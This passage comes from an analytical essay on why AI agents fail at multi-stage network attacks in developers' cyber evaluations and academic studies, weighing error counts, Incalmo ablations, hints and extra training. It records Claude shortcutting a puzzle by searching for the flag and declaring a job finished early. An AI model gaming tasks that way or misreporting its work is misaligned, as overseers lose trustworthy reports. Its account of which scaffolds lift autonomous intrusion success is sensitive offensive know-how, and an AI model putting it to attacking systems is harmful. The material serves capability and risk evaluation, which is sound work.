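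They also don't describe an agent abandoning a foothold, meaning control of one machine from which an attack can continue. Claude's early stopping comes closest, because the agent ended the attack with data still to collect, but it quit rather than lost access. Anthropic, writing about Claude, and OpenAI, writing about the short runs of gpt-5-thinking, both describe an agent that quit too soon. This is the closest the developers come to agreeing on a cause, and it isn't one of the four common explanations.

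### What reading transcripts can show

Reading even one transcript can establish that a model sometimes behaves a certain way, as when Claude copied some of the data and declared the job finished. Reading also catches things that automatic scoring misses. Claude solved one of Anthropic's puzzles by searching the file system for the flag instead of attacking the program, which would look like an ordinary success in the scores. ChatGPT agent identified the web server's username more often than other OpenAI models did, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed the name by brute force. A milestone count alone would have recorded this as progress along the intended route.

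Reading a few transcripts is a poor way to establish how common an error is. Suppose someone reads five of Claude's 120 failed network transcripts, chosen at random, and sees the same mistake in two of them. The true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. In practice, people also pick transcripts that catch their attention. Anthropic's card has a section called "Interesting Transcripts" with three examples. All three end in success, and none illustrates either of the remarks about why Claude failed on networks.

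Someone who reads only failed runs can mistake ordinary errors for the cause of failure. In Pattern Labs' case study in the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking solved a four-machine network that o3 had failed to solve. The model first attacked the target directly, before scanning the network, and got nowhere. It then scanned, found the files it needed, and briefly tried two other machines without success before settling on the attack that worked. If the run had failed, attacking before scanning would have been a convincing explanation.

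Hindsight is probably the hardest problem to avoid. OpenAI said that o1 sometimes stuck with a failing strategy, while Pattern Labs said that a later OpenAI model abandoned strategies over minor setbacks. Both may be accurate, but someone who reads a transcript already knowing the solution can describe almost any failure as either giving up too early on an approach that would have worked or persisting with one that wouldn't. The agent didn't know which approach would work, so changing course may have been reasonable given what it had seen, and the same habit may have helped the agent succeed in other runs.

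A fairer test, which none of the developers reports running, would hide each run's outcome from the experts judging it. Someone could cut each transcript off at the moment the agent changed strategy, mix successful and failed runs together, and ask the experts whether the change was sensible. If they objected equally often in both groups, changing strategy would be a weak explanation for the failures.

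### Runs without refusals

The developers checked one other possible explanation, that the model refused to attack or held back partway through. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both the production version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a helpful-only version without the usual refusals. It ran Claude without safeguards on the three large ranges.

This makes refusal an unlikely reason for Claude's failures, although Anthropic doesn't list the two versions' cyber scores separately. OpenAI did publish the comparison for o3 and o4-mini, and neither model solved Online Retailer unaided, with or without refusals.

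The comparison depends on the two versions being otherwise equally skilled, which they may not be. On a set of questions about human pathogens reported in the GPT-5 card, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 43% and the ordinary version scored 54%. If a helpful-only model is also slightly less capable at hacking, refusals could account for some of the ordinary version's failures even when the two score the same. This seems unlikely to matter much when both scores are zero.

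### Why the explanations are so short

Developers can fairly argue that a system card is meant to establish whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which often doesn't depend on why the model failed. Anthropic planned to run its hardest cyber challenges if Claude solved medium ones in three categories, including networks and attacks on remote programs, or if experts judged it a significant advance for unsophisticated attackers. Claude solved no medium challenges involving networks or remote programs. Anthropic skipped the hardest tests, and a careful analysis of the failed runs would probably not have changed that decision. OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5 met its threshold for high cyber risk, and the model never solved four of the five ranges unaided, which was strong evidence that it did not.

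The reason for a failure affects how long such a verdict will hold. OpenAI acknowledges in several cards that its puzzle scores are probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold could raise them. If an agent fails only because it stops too soon, an attacker can fix that with a line of instructions. If it can't break into the server, the attacker may have to wait for a better model, though perhaps not for long. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a later OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 multi-stage attack scenarios.

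The time it takes to label failed runs is a weaker excuse. Zhang and colleagues' experts, who labelled failed runs of other kinds of agent, needed about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, labelling all 120 of Claude's network runs would take about 55 hours. Intrusion logs may well be longer, but developers wouldn't need to label all of them to estimate roughly how often a behaviour described with "tends to" occurred. This kind of work was also possible at the time. According to the GPT-5 card, METR classified failures in its own tests of gpt-5-thinking and identified at least seven tasks where it was confident that the model had failed for lack of ability rather than because of a fault in the test.

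Developers could also argue that details would help attackers, but this doesn't fit very well with what the companies did publish. A precise account of what stops an agent would show someone building a better attack tool what to fix. But Meta released the code for its ransomware test, and OpenAI published the intended route through its first two ranges, step by step. Those details would help an attacker much more than the number of runs in which an agent stopped early. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI says that it left information potentially useful to attackers out of its public summary of safeguards, but it says this about biology, not the cyber tests.

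## Errors counted in run logs against a known solution

None of those remarks included a count of errors. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, an early version of *Incalmo*. The group, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, found earlier explanations, such as OpenAI's remarks about o1, too general, so they wrote out a working attack on a network and compared the agent's commands with it.

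### A small attack graph

The comparison relies on an attack graph, a map of the possible routes through an attack. Its points are states, or stages of the attack, such as "controls the web server", and its arrows are actions that take the attacker from one state to another. An attack succeeds fully if it reaches every state marked as a goal.

Take an invented network with a web server that has a known weakness and a database behind it. The attacker has to reach six states:

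1. It knows that the web server exists.
2. It knows the server's weakness.
3. It controls the server.
4. It has the database password, which is in a file on the server.
5. It controls the database.
6. It has a copy of the data, which is the goal.

The reference solution has six commands, one for each state. Now suppose an agent sends five commands from its own machine and gives up.

| Agent's command | Mark | Reason |
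|---|---|---|
| Scan for machines | Correct | Finds the web server |
| Scan the server for weaknesses, with a wrong setting | Wrongly executed | Right tool, but it reports no weaknesses |
| Guess passwords for the server | Irrelevant | The solution involves no password guessing |
| Look for hidden web pages | Irrelevant | The solution doesn't use this tool |
| Attack the server's mail service | Irrelevant | The mail service has no weakness |

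The agent reached one of the six states, or 17%. Of its commands, 60% were irrelevant, 20% were wrongly executed and 20% were correct.

Singer and colleagues used the same three marks for commands: irrelevant, correct and wrongly executed. A command was irrelevant if no command in the reference solution used the same tool on the same machine. A relevant command was correct if it had the right settings and no syntax errors, and the early version also required the expected output. All other relevant commands counted as wrongly executed. They searched the output for keywords, such as a machine's address or the catalogue number of a vulnerability, to find out which states an agent had reached. They also checked the irrelevant commands by hand for any that belonged to a solution they had overlooked, and found none.

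This definition of "irrelevant" is a bit odd because the machine that has to match the solution is the one where the command runs, not the one it targets. Until an agent captures another machine, all its commands run on the attacker's own computer, so their relevance depends only on the choice of tool. A scan of a dead-end machine could therefore count as "relevant", while a sensible check would count as "irrelevant" if the solution doesn't use that tool.

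### What the counts were

The November 2025 version of the paper covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an ordinary command shell, the models reached between 1% and 30% of the required states. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of their commands were irrelevant and 6–41% were wrongly executed.

The May 2025 version tested a different set of three models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5. It reports the same range for states reached, but 28–81% for irrelevant commands and 9–32% for incorrectly executed commands.

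The share of states reached is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the shape of the network. The network modelled on the Equifax breach has 246 states. Forty-eight are goals, one for each database, and most of the others are presumably steps towards a particular database. A single mistake at the first web server can therefore limit an agent to about 1% of the states.

The early version gives a more informative count. Across 30 runs on two networks, the models sent 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, and 229 of these were scans that found machines. Singer and colleagues concluded that the models could reliably do only reconnaissance. That seems slightly generous, since reconnaissance includes finding weaknesses, and the models often got those scans wrong. Still, the count is better evidence that agents stall during reconnaissance than anything in the system cards,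 because OpenAI's agents had found the servers they needed before they got stuck.

### Forty-one per cent of what?

The early version is inconsistent about whether the wrongly executed commands made up 9–32% of the relevant commands, as the text has it, or 9–32% of all commands, as the chart's caption has it. In the invented run above, the one bad scan is 50% of the relevant commands and 20% of all commands.

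The later figure of 6–41% implies very different performance depending on whether it is a share of relevant commands or of all commands. If it is a share of relevant commands, even the worst model got most of them right. If it is a share of all commands, the worst model got at least 77% of its relevant commands wrong. This is because at least 47% of commands were irrelevant, so at most 53% were relevant, and 41 divided by 53 is about 77%.

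The chart in the early version sorts all commands into the three groups, so its percentages are more naturally read as shares of all commands. If the later figure is also a share of all commands, at least one model usually failed even when it had picked a suitable tool. The 41% figure would then understate a serious problem with execution.

### Dead ends in hindsight

Singer and colleagues wrote their solution with full knowledge of the network, but the agent started with little more than a range of addresses. For example, they marked password guessing as irrelevant because it could not work on either of the networks they analysed in detail. The agent could not have known this in advance. A professional tester would probably have tried a few passwords too, and those attempts would also have been marked irrelevant.

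Exploring a network therefore normally involves some irrelevant commands, and it isn't clear how many are too many. It's hard to say whether 47% is bad without the figure for a human expert attacking the same network for the first time, or for successful runs by an agent with the same shell. A figure of 90% looks bad for any attacker, but it doesn't show what went wrong first.

In the invented run, irrelevant commands are the most common problem, at 60%. But the agent started guessing passwords only because a misconfigured scan had wrongly reported that the server had no weaknesses. Correcting the scan's setting might have saved the run, while banning password guesses would not have helped. Singer and colleagues recognise that a bad command can cause later failures, and describe scans that went wrong in this way, but their percentages give every command the same weight.

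The choice of networks probably also raised the share of irrelevant commands. Most of the networks had only one successful path. The Equifax network had two, but no agent in the early tests reached the point where they split. A single path makes commands much easier to mark, but an idea that would have worked on a more typical company network, with several ways in, counts as irrelevant here.

The marking took a lot of manual work, so it covers only two networks, although the benchmark had grown to 40 by November. One is the Equifax network, and the other is a chain of 25 machines, each holding the credentials for one other machine. The early version says they were chosen because the models did best on one and worst on the other, while the later version describes both as the networks where the agent did best. If the later description is right, the percentages may be too favourable for the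 other 38 networks.

### Fragile footholds and a crowded context

The November version adds two explanations that don't fit the three marks. Singer and colleagues found that agents had only fragile control of the machines they captured. This could easily end an intrusion, because everything the agent does deeper in the network goes through those machines. In their toolkit, a separate command-and-control server keeps the connection open, so the model doesn't have to.

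*CyberPersistBench* (2026) offers some independent evidence that getting onto a machine and keeping footholds on several are different abilities. It has 65 tasks that involve more than one machine, and agents get access through an authorised channel instead of breaking in. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro each ran installation commands on at least one machine in 67.7% of these tasks, but they differed considerably in how often they established lasting footholds on all the required machines.

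Singer and colleagues' other explanation is that an overloaded context likely contributed to failure, but they didn't measure the effect. In one run, 108 commands and their output came to 54,000 tokens.

All three models could have read 54,000 tokens at once, since even the smallest limit, GPT-4o's, is 128,000. The agent's early discoveries therefore didn't have to drop out of view, so the explanation has to be that models use a long context less well than a short one. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* In their test, accuracy was 94% until the context was about 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. For GPT-4o, 54,000 tokens is 42% of the limit, roughly where the decline began, and for the other two models it is a smaller share. If their result carries over, the effect on this run was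 probably small.

### Wrong commands in successful runs

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* shows that an attack can make progress even when many of its commands are invalid. The study used a practice network of five Windows servers with many ways in. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and gave tasks to GPT-4o, which wrote the commands. In six two-hour runs, an average of 35.9% of the commands were invalid, yet every run compromised at least one user account.

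The study's results for each run, sorted here by the share of invalid commands, show no sign that fewer errors meant more success:

| Run | Invalid commands | Accounts compromised | Leads left unfollowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.7% | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 37.8% | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 34.7% | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 31.9% | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 1 | 6 |

The three runs with the most errors compromised eight accounts in total, while the other three runs compromised three accounts. This could well be luck, since a split this clean, in either direction, would turn up about one time in ten if errors and success were unrelated. An agent may also make more mistakes when it tries more ambitious attacks. Either way, the share of wrong commands seems to be a poor guide to how far an attack got.

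Judging by the logs, many errors did little harm because the agent often corrected them or tried another tool. When a tool rejected a command with a clear message, GPT-4o usually fixed the command. One tool printed its instructions in response to a common mistake. A password-cracking program failed in 32 of its 34 uses, mostly because the stolen passwords were in the wrong format, but the agent often switched to a different program.

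Errors caused more trouble when the tool accepted the command and then failed for what looked like another reason. Several tools reported a network problem when the fault was a malformed username or address. Counting the errors the agent could see separately from those it couldn't would probably predict failure better than a single percentage.

### A password lost between two models

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* also describes an agent losing a credential it had already captured. GPT-4o obtained a password hash (a scrambled form of the password) and reported it to o1, which added it to the plan. o1 then told GPT-4o to crack that user's password but left the hash out of the instructions. GPT-4o's memory was wiped after every task, so it had to search its files for the hash or capture it again.

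The password hash was still in the plan, but GPT-4o never received it, so a longer context would not have helped. The way the software divided the work was at least partly responsible for the error, although from GPT-4o's commands alone it would look as if the agent had forgotten the password. The study does not count how often this happened.

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five hacking systems. Two researchers independently sorted the failures by cause, then settled their disagreements. They attributed 26% of the failures to a missing tool or wrong syntax, 18% to forgetting (which includes losing credentials found during reconnaissance), and 16% to committing too early to one line of attack. Another 12% were failures to join up stages that had each succeeded, and 12% came from a poor balance between exploring and attacking, such as scanning without ever moving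 on to an attack. The remaining 16% came from misread output or gaps in knowledge.

These shares add up to 100%, so each run seems to have only one label. A run in which the agent forgot a password and also misused a tool would count only once, so the figure for forgetting could be too low or too high. The shares also depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since the 200 runs include web puzzles and single machines as well as attacks on the five-server network. Problems with tools and knowledge accounted for 68% of failures on the web puzzles, which usually took one to three steps. On the network, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of failures came from problems with planning or keeping track.

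Older systems seem to have lost session context more often. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes 195 failed trials with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which the researchers also compared with a standard solution. They listed lost session context as a cause of failure in 74 trials (38%). Deng and colleagues used different categories and targets, so the drop from 38% to their 18% is only weak evidence of improvement.

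Some newer agents have nearly the opposite problem. In several runs in *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to later steps as if they had working credentials, even though every attempt to obtain any had failed. A better record of stolen passwords would help such an agent only if it checked the record and acted on it.

### What counts as repeating a command

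In all six runs of *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, o1 issued the same task more than five times in a row at least once. It would probably have compromised more accounts without this repetition. An average of 6.5 promising leads per run were still in the plan when the two hours ended, so o1 had used its time on other things rather than losing track of them. But every run contained a loop like this, including those that compromised three accounts, so loops can't explain why some runs did better than others.

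*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) compares lost runs with successful ones, a comparison missing from most of the developers' remarks. One agent used GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a network layout it had not seen before. It lost 13 runs, 12 of them after using up its allowance of actions. The lost runs contained more repeated actions than the successful ones, but the repetition may have been a symptom of being stuck, not the cause. A second agent's repetition increased with the length of the run, so some of the difference between lost and successful runs may just reflect how long they lasted.

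In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at three failed attacks by Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, each on a single machine. They had prepared a 14-step checklist for each target, and the runs completed 7, 9 and 7 steps. In all three, the agent kept trying variations of a tactic that wasn't working, although it had already found something that could have taken it further. On one machine, the password was a file's name, but the agent tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten rounds guessing.

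Only one of the three runs involved forgetting. For most of that run, the agent kept analysing the same captured network traffic as though it had never seen it. It then found a useful web address hidden in a program, but mistook it for a memory address and pursued that mistaken idea until the run ended. Forgetting wasted a lot of time, but the misreading finally stopped the attack. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning was the main limit in these runs.

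Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, put more weight on memory, naming memory management as a key factor in how well hacking systems performed. They ran 13 systems on the same set of web challenges, and more than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, since three runs on two machines can't show much about hacking agents in general, and web challenges may strain an agent's memory differently from a network.

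How much an agent repeats itself also depends on what counts as repetition. Lovelace and colleagues ran a newer system with Claude Opus 5 on a harder machine. It failed three times, after 56 to 59 tasks per run, and in two of those runs it never attempted an exploit. No task had the same objective as an earlier one, but 20 to 25 times per run the agent returned to a part of the machine it had already examined. Each return followed new evidence, so Lovelace and colleagues think the agent was dividing the same job into ever smaller pieces, which a quick reading of the transcripts could easily mistake for a loop.

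## Experiments that removed the suspected cause

Nobody could tell from logs alone whether planning or memory was the main problem, because logs don't show what would have happened with a better plan or a better memory. An experiment can get closer to an answer by supplying what the agent is thought to lack. If that lack caused the failures, the agent should then succeed where it failed before.

These experiments are harder to interpret when an agent lacks several things at once. Suppose an attack requires keeping track of passwords and writing a working exploit, and the agent can do neither. Fixing either problem alone changes nothing, so someone who tested the fixes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If the agent has both fixes, removing either one reduces success to zero, so each seems to account for the whole improvement. An ablation, which removes a component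 to measure its effect, can therefore show that the component is necessary but not how much of the improvement it caused.

### How Incalmo divides the work

Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo in response to their own counts of irrelevant and wrongly executed commands. They stopped having the model write commands, rather than trying to improve the ones it wrote.

With Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for passwords and data, and copy data out. It writes a few lines of code that name the task and the machines involved. A fixed program that contains no language model then carries out the task. To move to a certain server, for example, the program looks up the weaknesses already found there, searches a small library for a matching exploit and runs it.

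Incalmo keeps a database of information gathered during the attack and updates it after each task. A second service uses this database to find which routes are open from the machines the agent already controls. Both the model and the fixed programs can query the database and the second service.

Each part of the toolkit therefore addresses a diagnosed problem. The fixed programs address badly executed commands, the short menu of tasks addresses irrelevant commands, and the database addresses lost state and a crowded context.

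### Thirty-seven networks instead of three

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo. It succeeded on only 3 with an ordinary command shell and a prompt that Singer and colleagues had written with an expert at an AI company. Capturing one asset again counted as success. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

Sonnet 4 captured more assets with Incalmo than with the shell on 37 networks and the same number on the other three. Those three must be the ones where it captured nothing with Incalmo, so it captured nothing with the shell there either.

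On the Equifax network, four older models reached 0.8% of the required states with a shell and over 99% with Incalmo. This is strong evidence that the toolkit had been missing something. It also shows that the earlier failures revealed little about the later stages of an attack.

In the early tests, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 each made five attempts on each of ten networks. In their best attempts, models captured at least one asset on nine networks, but every asset on only five. Only Claude Haiku 3.5 captured every asset in all five attempts, and it did so on only one network, which was inspired by the Colonial Pipeline attack.

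### Taking the toolkit apart

Singer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo. They ran these ablations with the older models, on either all ten early networks or three of them, so the results are only indirect evidence of what caused Sonnet 4's jump from 3 to 37.

| Change to Incalmo | Result | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | No asset captured by any of nine models on any of 10 networks | Models go wrong when assembling low-level steps |
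| No access to the two services for the model | At least partial success on 1–5 fewer networks | Lost state, poor choice of route, or both |
| Language-model agents in place of all the fixed programs | No success on any of 3 networks | Small execution errors add up |
| A language-model agent in place of one fixed program | Often at least partial success | Most of the separate skills are present |

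In the first ablation, the models could still query both services, so they had an up-to-date record of the network and a list of open routes, but they captured nothing. Fixing lost state alone therefore did not help these models. The result fits the execution diagnosis better, because the ablation had removed the software that combined small steps into complete tasks.

The comparison is imperfect because the models also had no ordinary shell. Incalmo's services work only with predefined actions, so the models had to choose from the 19 available. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly worse this way than with a shell, which had let it capture something on one network. The restricted set of actions may itself have hurt performance.

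The second ablation gives some support to the diagnosis of lost state, but it removed the model's access to two services at once. Without them, the model had to remember what it found and also work out for itself where to go next. The fixed programs kept their access to both services, so the experiment doesn't show how the toolkit would perform with no record at all.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Singer and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o mini, which had partial success on two networks without the services and on all of them with the services. If "all" means all ten, the gain of eight networks is outside their range of 1 to 5, and the example conflicts with their statement that every model failed on one of the ten.

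In the last two experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the tasks and other copies of Sonnet 3.5 carried them out. The model could replace most of the programs individually but not all of them together, which is unsurprising because an attack succeeds only if every task in it does. Suppose an attack uses each of the five tasks once, the fixed programs never fail, and a language-model agent completes any task 60% of the time. Replacing one program leaves a 60% chance of completing the attack, and replacing all five leaves 8%. The drop would be steeper in a real attack, which uses some tasks many times.

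A run with these agents could cost $30, so Singer and colleagues limited each agent to ten interactions per task, which may have made the drop worse. An agent that needed twelve would have failed because it reached the limit, as Google DeepMind's agent may have done at 30 commands.

The developers describe the agents as promising at four of the five tasks, leaving out searching a captured machine for passwords and data. If the agents were weakest at that task, some attacks may have failed because the agent never found the credentials, not because it found them and then lost them. Three networks are too few to establish whether this happened.

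### Exploits, execution and planning together

Incalmo changes three things at once, which is the main objection to treating it as a test of any one diagnosis. It supplies working exploits, executes them correctly, and reduces a huge number of possible commands to five tasks. A model that fails without the toolkit and succeeds with it could have lacked knowledge, care or a sensible plan.

The toolkit also suits the test unusually well, because its library of nine exploits is enough for every network in the benchmark. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones for real networks. The small library also works as a hint. Irrelevant commands disappear partly because the toolkit doesn't offer them. For example, an agent can't spend time guessing passwords if no available task involves it.

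The ablations address part of this objection. The 19 low-level actions included ready-made exploits, and no model succeeded with them, so having the exploits wasn't enough. When a Sonnet 3.5 agent replaced the program for moving between machines, it had to write its own exploit code, and the attack still captured at least one asset on each of the three networks, so ready-made exploits weren't strictly necessary either. Missing exploit knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, at least where the weakness is publicly known and a scan has already identified it.

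Execution is harder to separate from planning. Small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it on nine of the ten networks. For example, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied all 25 files from a chain of machines, while the larger Sonnet 3.5, using a shell, copied one. Singer and colleagues conclude that the toolkit matters more than the size of the model. That seems right for this benchmark, but it may be because Incalmo's five tasks and list of open routes leave very little to plan.

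A good way to check whether the model's planning mattered would be to run a simple script that tries each of the five tasks on every known machine until nothing new turns up. If the script did as well as Sonnet 4, the model's planning would have contributed almost nothing. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an existing attack tool that uses no language model, and it made little progress. But Caldera chose from its own library of over 1,000 actions, which is harder than choosing among five tasks.

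### Experiments that changed less at a time

Two later studies tested narrower fixes. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent with one component that corrects faulty commands and another that serves as its memory. The complete agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 50 without command correction, 46 without memory and 38 without either.

The separate losses of 9 and 13 runs add up to 22, close to the 21 lost when both components were removed, so the two seem to prevent different failures. The evidence for memory is stronger, since the nine-run loss without command repair could plausibly be luck in 70 runs. There is also direct evidence of faulty commands. In 16 of its 53 attempts to use a ready-made attack module, the agent had made the module up, and command repair rescued 10 of those 16 attempts. Google DeepMind described this kind of error when it said its model invented parameters,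 but here the errors were counted and a fix was tested.

*APT-Agent* also has some of the best evidence that agents repeat themselves because they forget. On one target, a chat server, the agent needed an average of 52 rounds to copy out the data when its memory component was removed, compared with 3 when it was present. The longer runs would have contained a great deal of repetition, most of which better memory removed.

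Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and included the five-server network. They started with a plain shell and added better tools, then a planning component, then a memory component.

| Components | Web challenges (score) | Servers taken on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68 | 2 |
| With tools and planning | 77 | 3 |
| With tools, planning and memory | 85 | 4 |

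Better tools helped most on the web challenges and not at all on the network. Deng and colleagues say the agent needed its memory component to retain the credentials for the fourth server. If so, this is the most direct test of the diagnosis that agents lose track of passwords, though the gain was one additional server. The plain agent also used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text from the context as new text arrives, so the memory component may have partly repaired a loss that the scaffold itself caused.

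Deng and colleagues added memory last, so their figures don't show whether it would have helped an agent without a planning component. The first ablation of Incalmo suggests it might not have helped.

These results seem to conflict with Incalmo's, where removing the high-level tasks badly hurt performance. GPT-5.2 may have made fewer basic errors than the older models, so better tools had less to fix. Alternatively, Incalmo's tasks may have helped mainly by simplifying the plan, which ordinary tools don't do. Running GPT-5.2 with Incalmo's 19 low-level actions would help to decide between these explanations, because it would be expected to do well only if the first were correct.

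### What the toolkit left unfixed

On four of the ten early networks, models using Incalmo succeeded only partially, often capturing one asset and then stopping, although the prompt told them to copy all the critical data. In many of these runs, the model could have found more paths to explore by querying the route service. The early stopping that Anthropic described in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card also happened with this toolkit.

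Lost state and bad commands are both poor explanations for this behaviour, because the intact record was available with one query and the fixed programs wrote the commands. Singer and colleagues speculate that the models had seen few examples of attacks on many machines, or of how to use a map of attack routes, but they didn't test this. An easier test would have been to make the software refuse to end a run while any route remained open. If the models had then captured the other assets, that would have shown they had stopped too early.

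Every model failed on the simulated company network, which had 40 machines. An attacker there had to scan once from outside, to find a vulnerable web server, and again from inside, to find a database management server that the first scan couldn't detect. Even the best models never ran the internal scan and pursued other possible targets instead. A better scanner would not have fixed this reconnaissance failure, because the toolkit's scanner already worked.

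A human attacker would probably have run the second scan out of habit. The agent's failure to run it may also be partly due to a fault in the toolkit. Incalmo's route service doesn't account for firewalls between parts of a network, so it can't determine that some machines are visible only from certain places. Singer and colleagues think accounting for firewalls would help.

The toolkit didn't prevent repetition either. In one run, Haiku 3.5 broke into all 15 outward-facing web servers twice before moving on to the databases. This wasted 35 minutes, but Haiku still got to the data. It had access to a record of which servers it controlled, so forgetting can't be the whole reason agents repeat themselves.

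### Hints and solution code

OpenAI took a more direct approach and told the model part of the answer in some runs. It tested o3, o4-mini and some older models on its first two ranges under three conditions. In normal runs, the model had only the goal and access to its first machine. In others, it also had hints that gave a rough plan. In the rest, it had partial code for the solution.

No model solved either range when given hints, but o3 and o4-mini solved both with fairly high accuracy when given the code. OpenAI scored the runs with code more strictly, by the success rate of single attempts. For the other runs, it estimated the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. The difference is therefore larger than the scores alone suggest.

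The hints for Online Retailer, the simulated shop, named the relevant parts of the network and gave a rough order for attacking them. If poor planning had been the only problem, the hints should have been enough for the models to succeed. The models got further with them but still failed. OpenAI reports that with hints, o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent reliably found the login page and the credentials but couldn't find a way to run their own code on the web server.

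In these runs, one difficult step on one machine finally stopped the agents, and giving them part of the code got them past it. They had already got past reconnaissance and had the password they needed, which is evidence against two of the common explanations, stalled scanning and lost credentials.

That step relies on a documented kind of weakness, and OpenAI says a model should have some success with each step on its own. If so, the surrounding network made the step harder, perhaps because the agent had more to keep track of or had to send its commands through a tunnel. Starting the agent already logged in to the shop's website would have tested this, since a failure there would have meant that the step itself was the problem.

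Success with solution code is much weaker evidence, because the code supplies knowledge, execution and much of the plan. Failure with the code is more informative. On Online Retailer, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled even with the code, and didn't always read it properly. OpenAI attributes the better results of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and instruction following, which kept them focused on the goal and helped them run complex commands through the tunnel. Hacking knowledge was therefore probably not the first thing to fix in the older models.

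A few months later, with the same kind of hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini became the first model to solve Online Retailer, though it still couldn't do so unaided. By then OpenAI had dropped the runs with solution code because they were too easy. The new model sometimes lacked only a rough plan. That diagnosis had been wrong for o3 but was at least partly right for this model, presumably because it could manage the step that had stopped o3.

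OpenAI's Taint Shared Content range comes closest to isolating the problem of chaining steps. According to OpenAI, it requires no deep expertise in any one area, only the ability to link several weaknesses in a mostly linear order. It isn't on OpenAI's list of ranges that the two GPT-5 models solved with hints. The models had a plan and faced no especially hard step, yet they didn't complete the chain. Anthropic remarked that Claude struggled to chain steps, and this result fits that remark better than any of Anthropic's own results do.

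### Extra training for gpt-oss

Training a model can also supply missing skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released it for anyone to download. They wanted to know how dangerous an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make the model.

Researchers trained a model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model practised with a terminal, common security tools and a web browser. The researchers then tested it on harder challenges it hadn't trained on and on OpenAI's five cyber ranges.

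After the training, scores on the professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. On the ranges, every model scored 0% without hints, including the trained version of gpt-oss, the original and the stronger o3. The original model never refused in the cyber tests, so refusals don't explain its failures.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures they observed to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, not to weaknesses specific to cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly. It misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, and sometimes gave up and guessed. It also had trouble formatting tool calls, underused hints on the ranges, and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

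The study's list of behaviours is more specific than most of the remarks in system cards, and it again includes an agent that quits early. But the study gives no count for any of these behaviours, and the list covers puzzles as well as ranges.

The unused hints also make OpenAI's other experiments harder to interpret. If a model was given a plan but hardly looked at it, the lack of a plan could still be why it failed. Counting how often agents followed each hint they were given would show how common this was.

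The training hardly improved the model's hacking, even on puzzles, so the experiment can't rule out a lack of hacking knowledge as the cause of the failures. Wallace and colleagues think the training added little because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in working as an agent, the area where they saw most of the failures. They also acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, and that more pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, might add knowledge that reinforcement learning can't.

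The puzzles also didn't fully match the ranges, because practice on isolated challenges does little to teach a model to keep control of several machines or reuse a password an hour after finding it. Training on small networks would have better tested whether practice could fix the failures on ranges.

Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none raised its scores by more than four percentage points. In one, the model proposed several next commands at each step and then chose the best. This might have helped if the model had often thought of the right command but failed to pick it, though the same model was doing the choosing. In another, they trained the model on successful runs by a forerunner of o3, which also made no real difference.

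Wallace and colleagues gave their gpt-oss agents a terminal and a browser, but nothing like Incalmo. They list this simple scaffold as a limitation. They cite the early Incalmo paper among the studies suggesting that software which tracks state and hands tasks to other agents could have raised the scores.

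## Later models on the same tests

Most developers never ran an experiment that removed a suspected cause of failure, but they did give the same tests to later models. A later model's success shows that the failure no longer happens every time, not that the original explanation was right. If a developer blamed a failed intrusion on forgotten passwords and the next model completed the attack, the new model may have remembered passwords better, but it may also have found a way in that needed no password or had ten times as long to try.

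### Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on one network

In January 2026, Anthropic compared two of its models on the simulated Equifax network. Each used a Linux machine with standard hacking tools but not the Incalmo toolkit.

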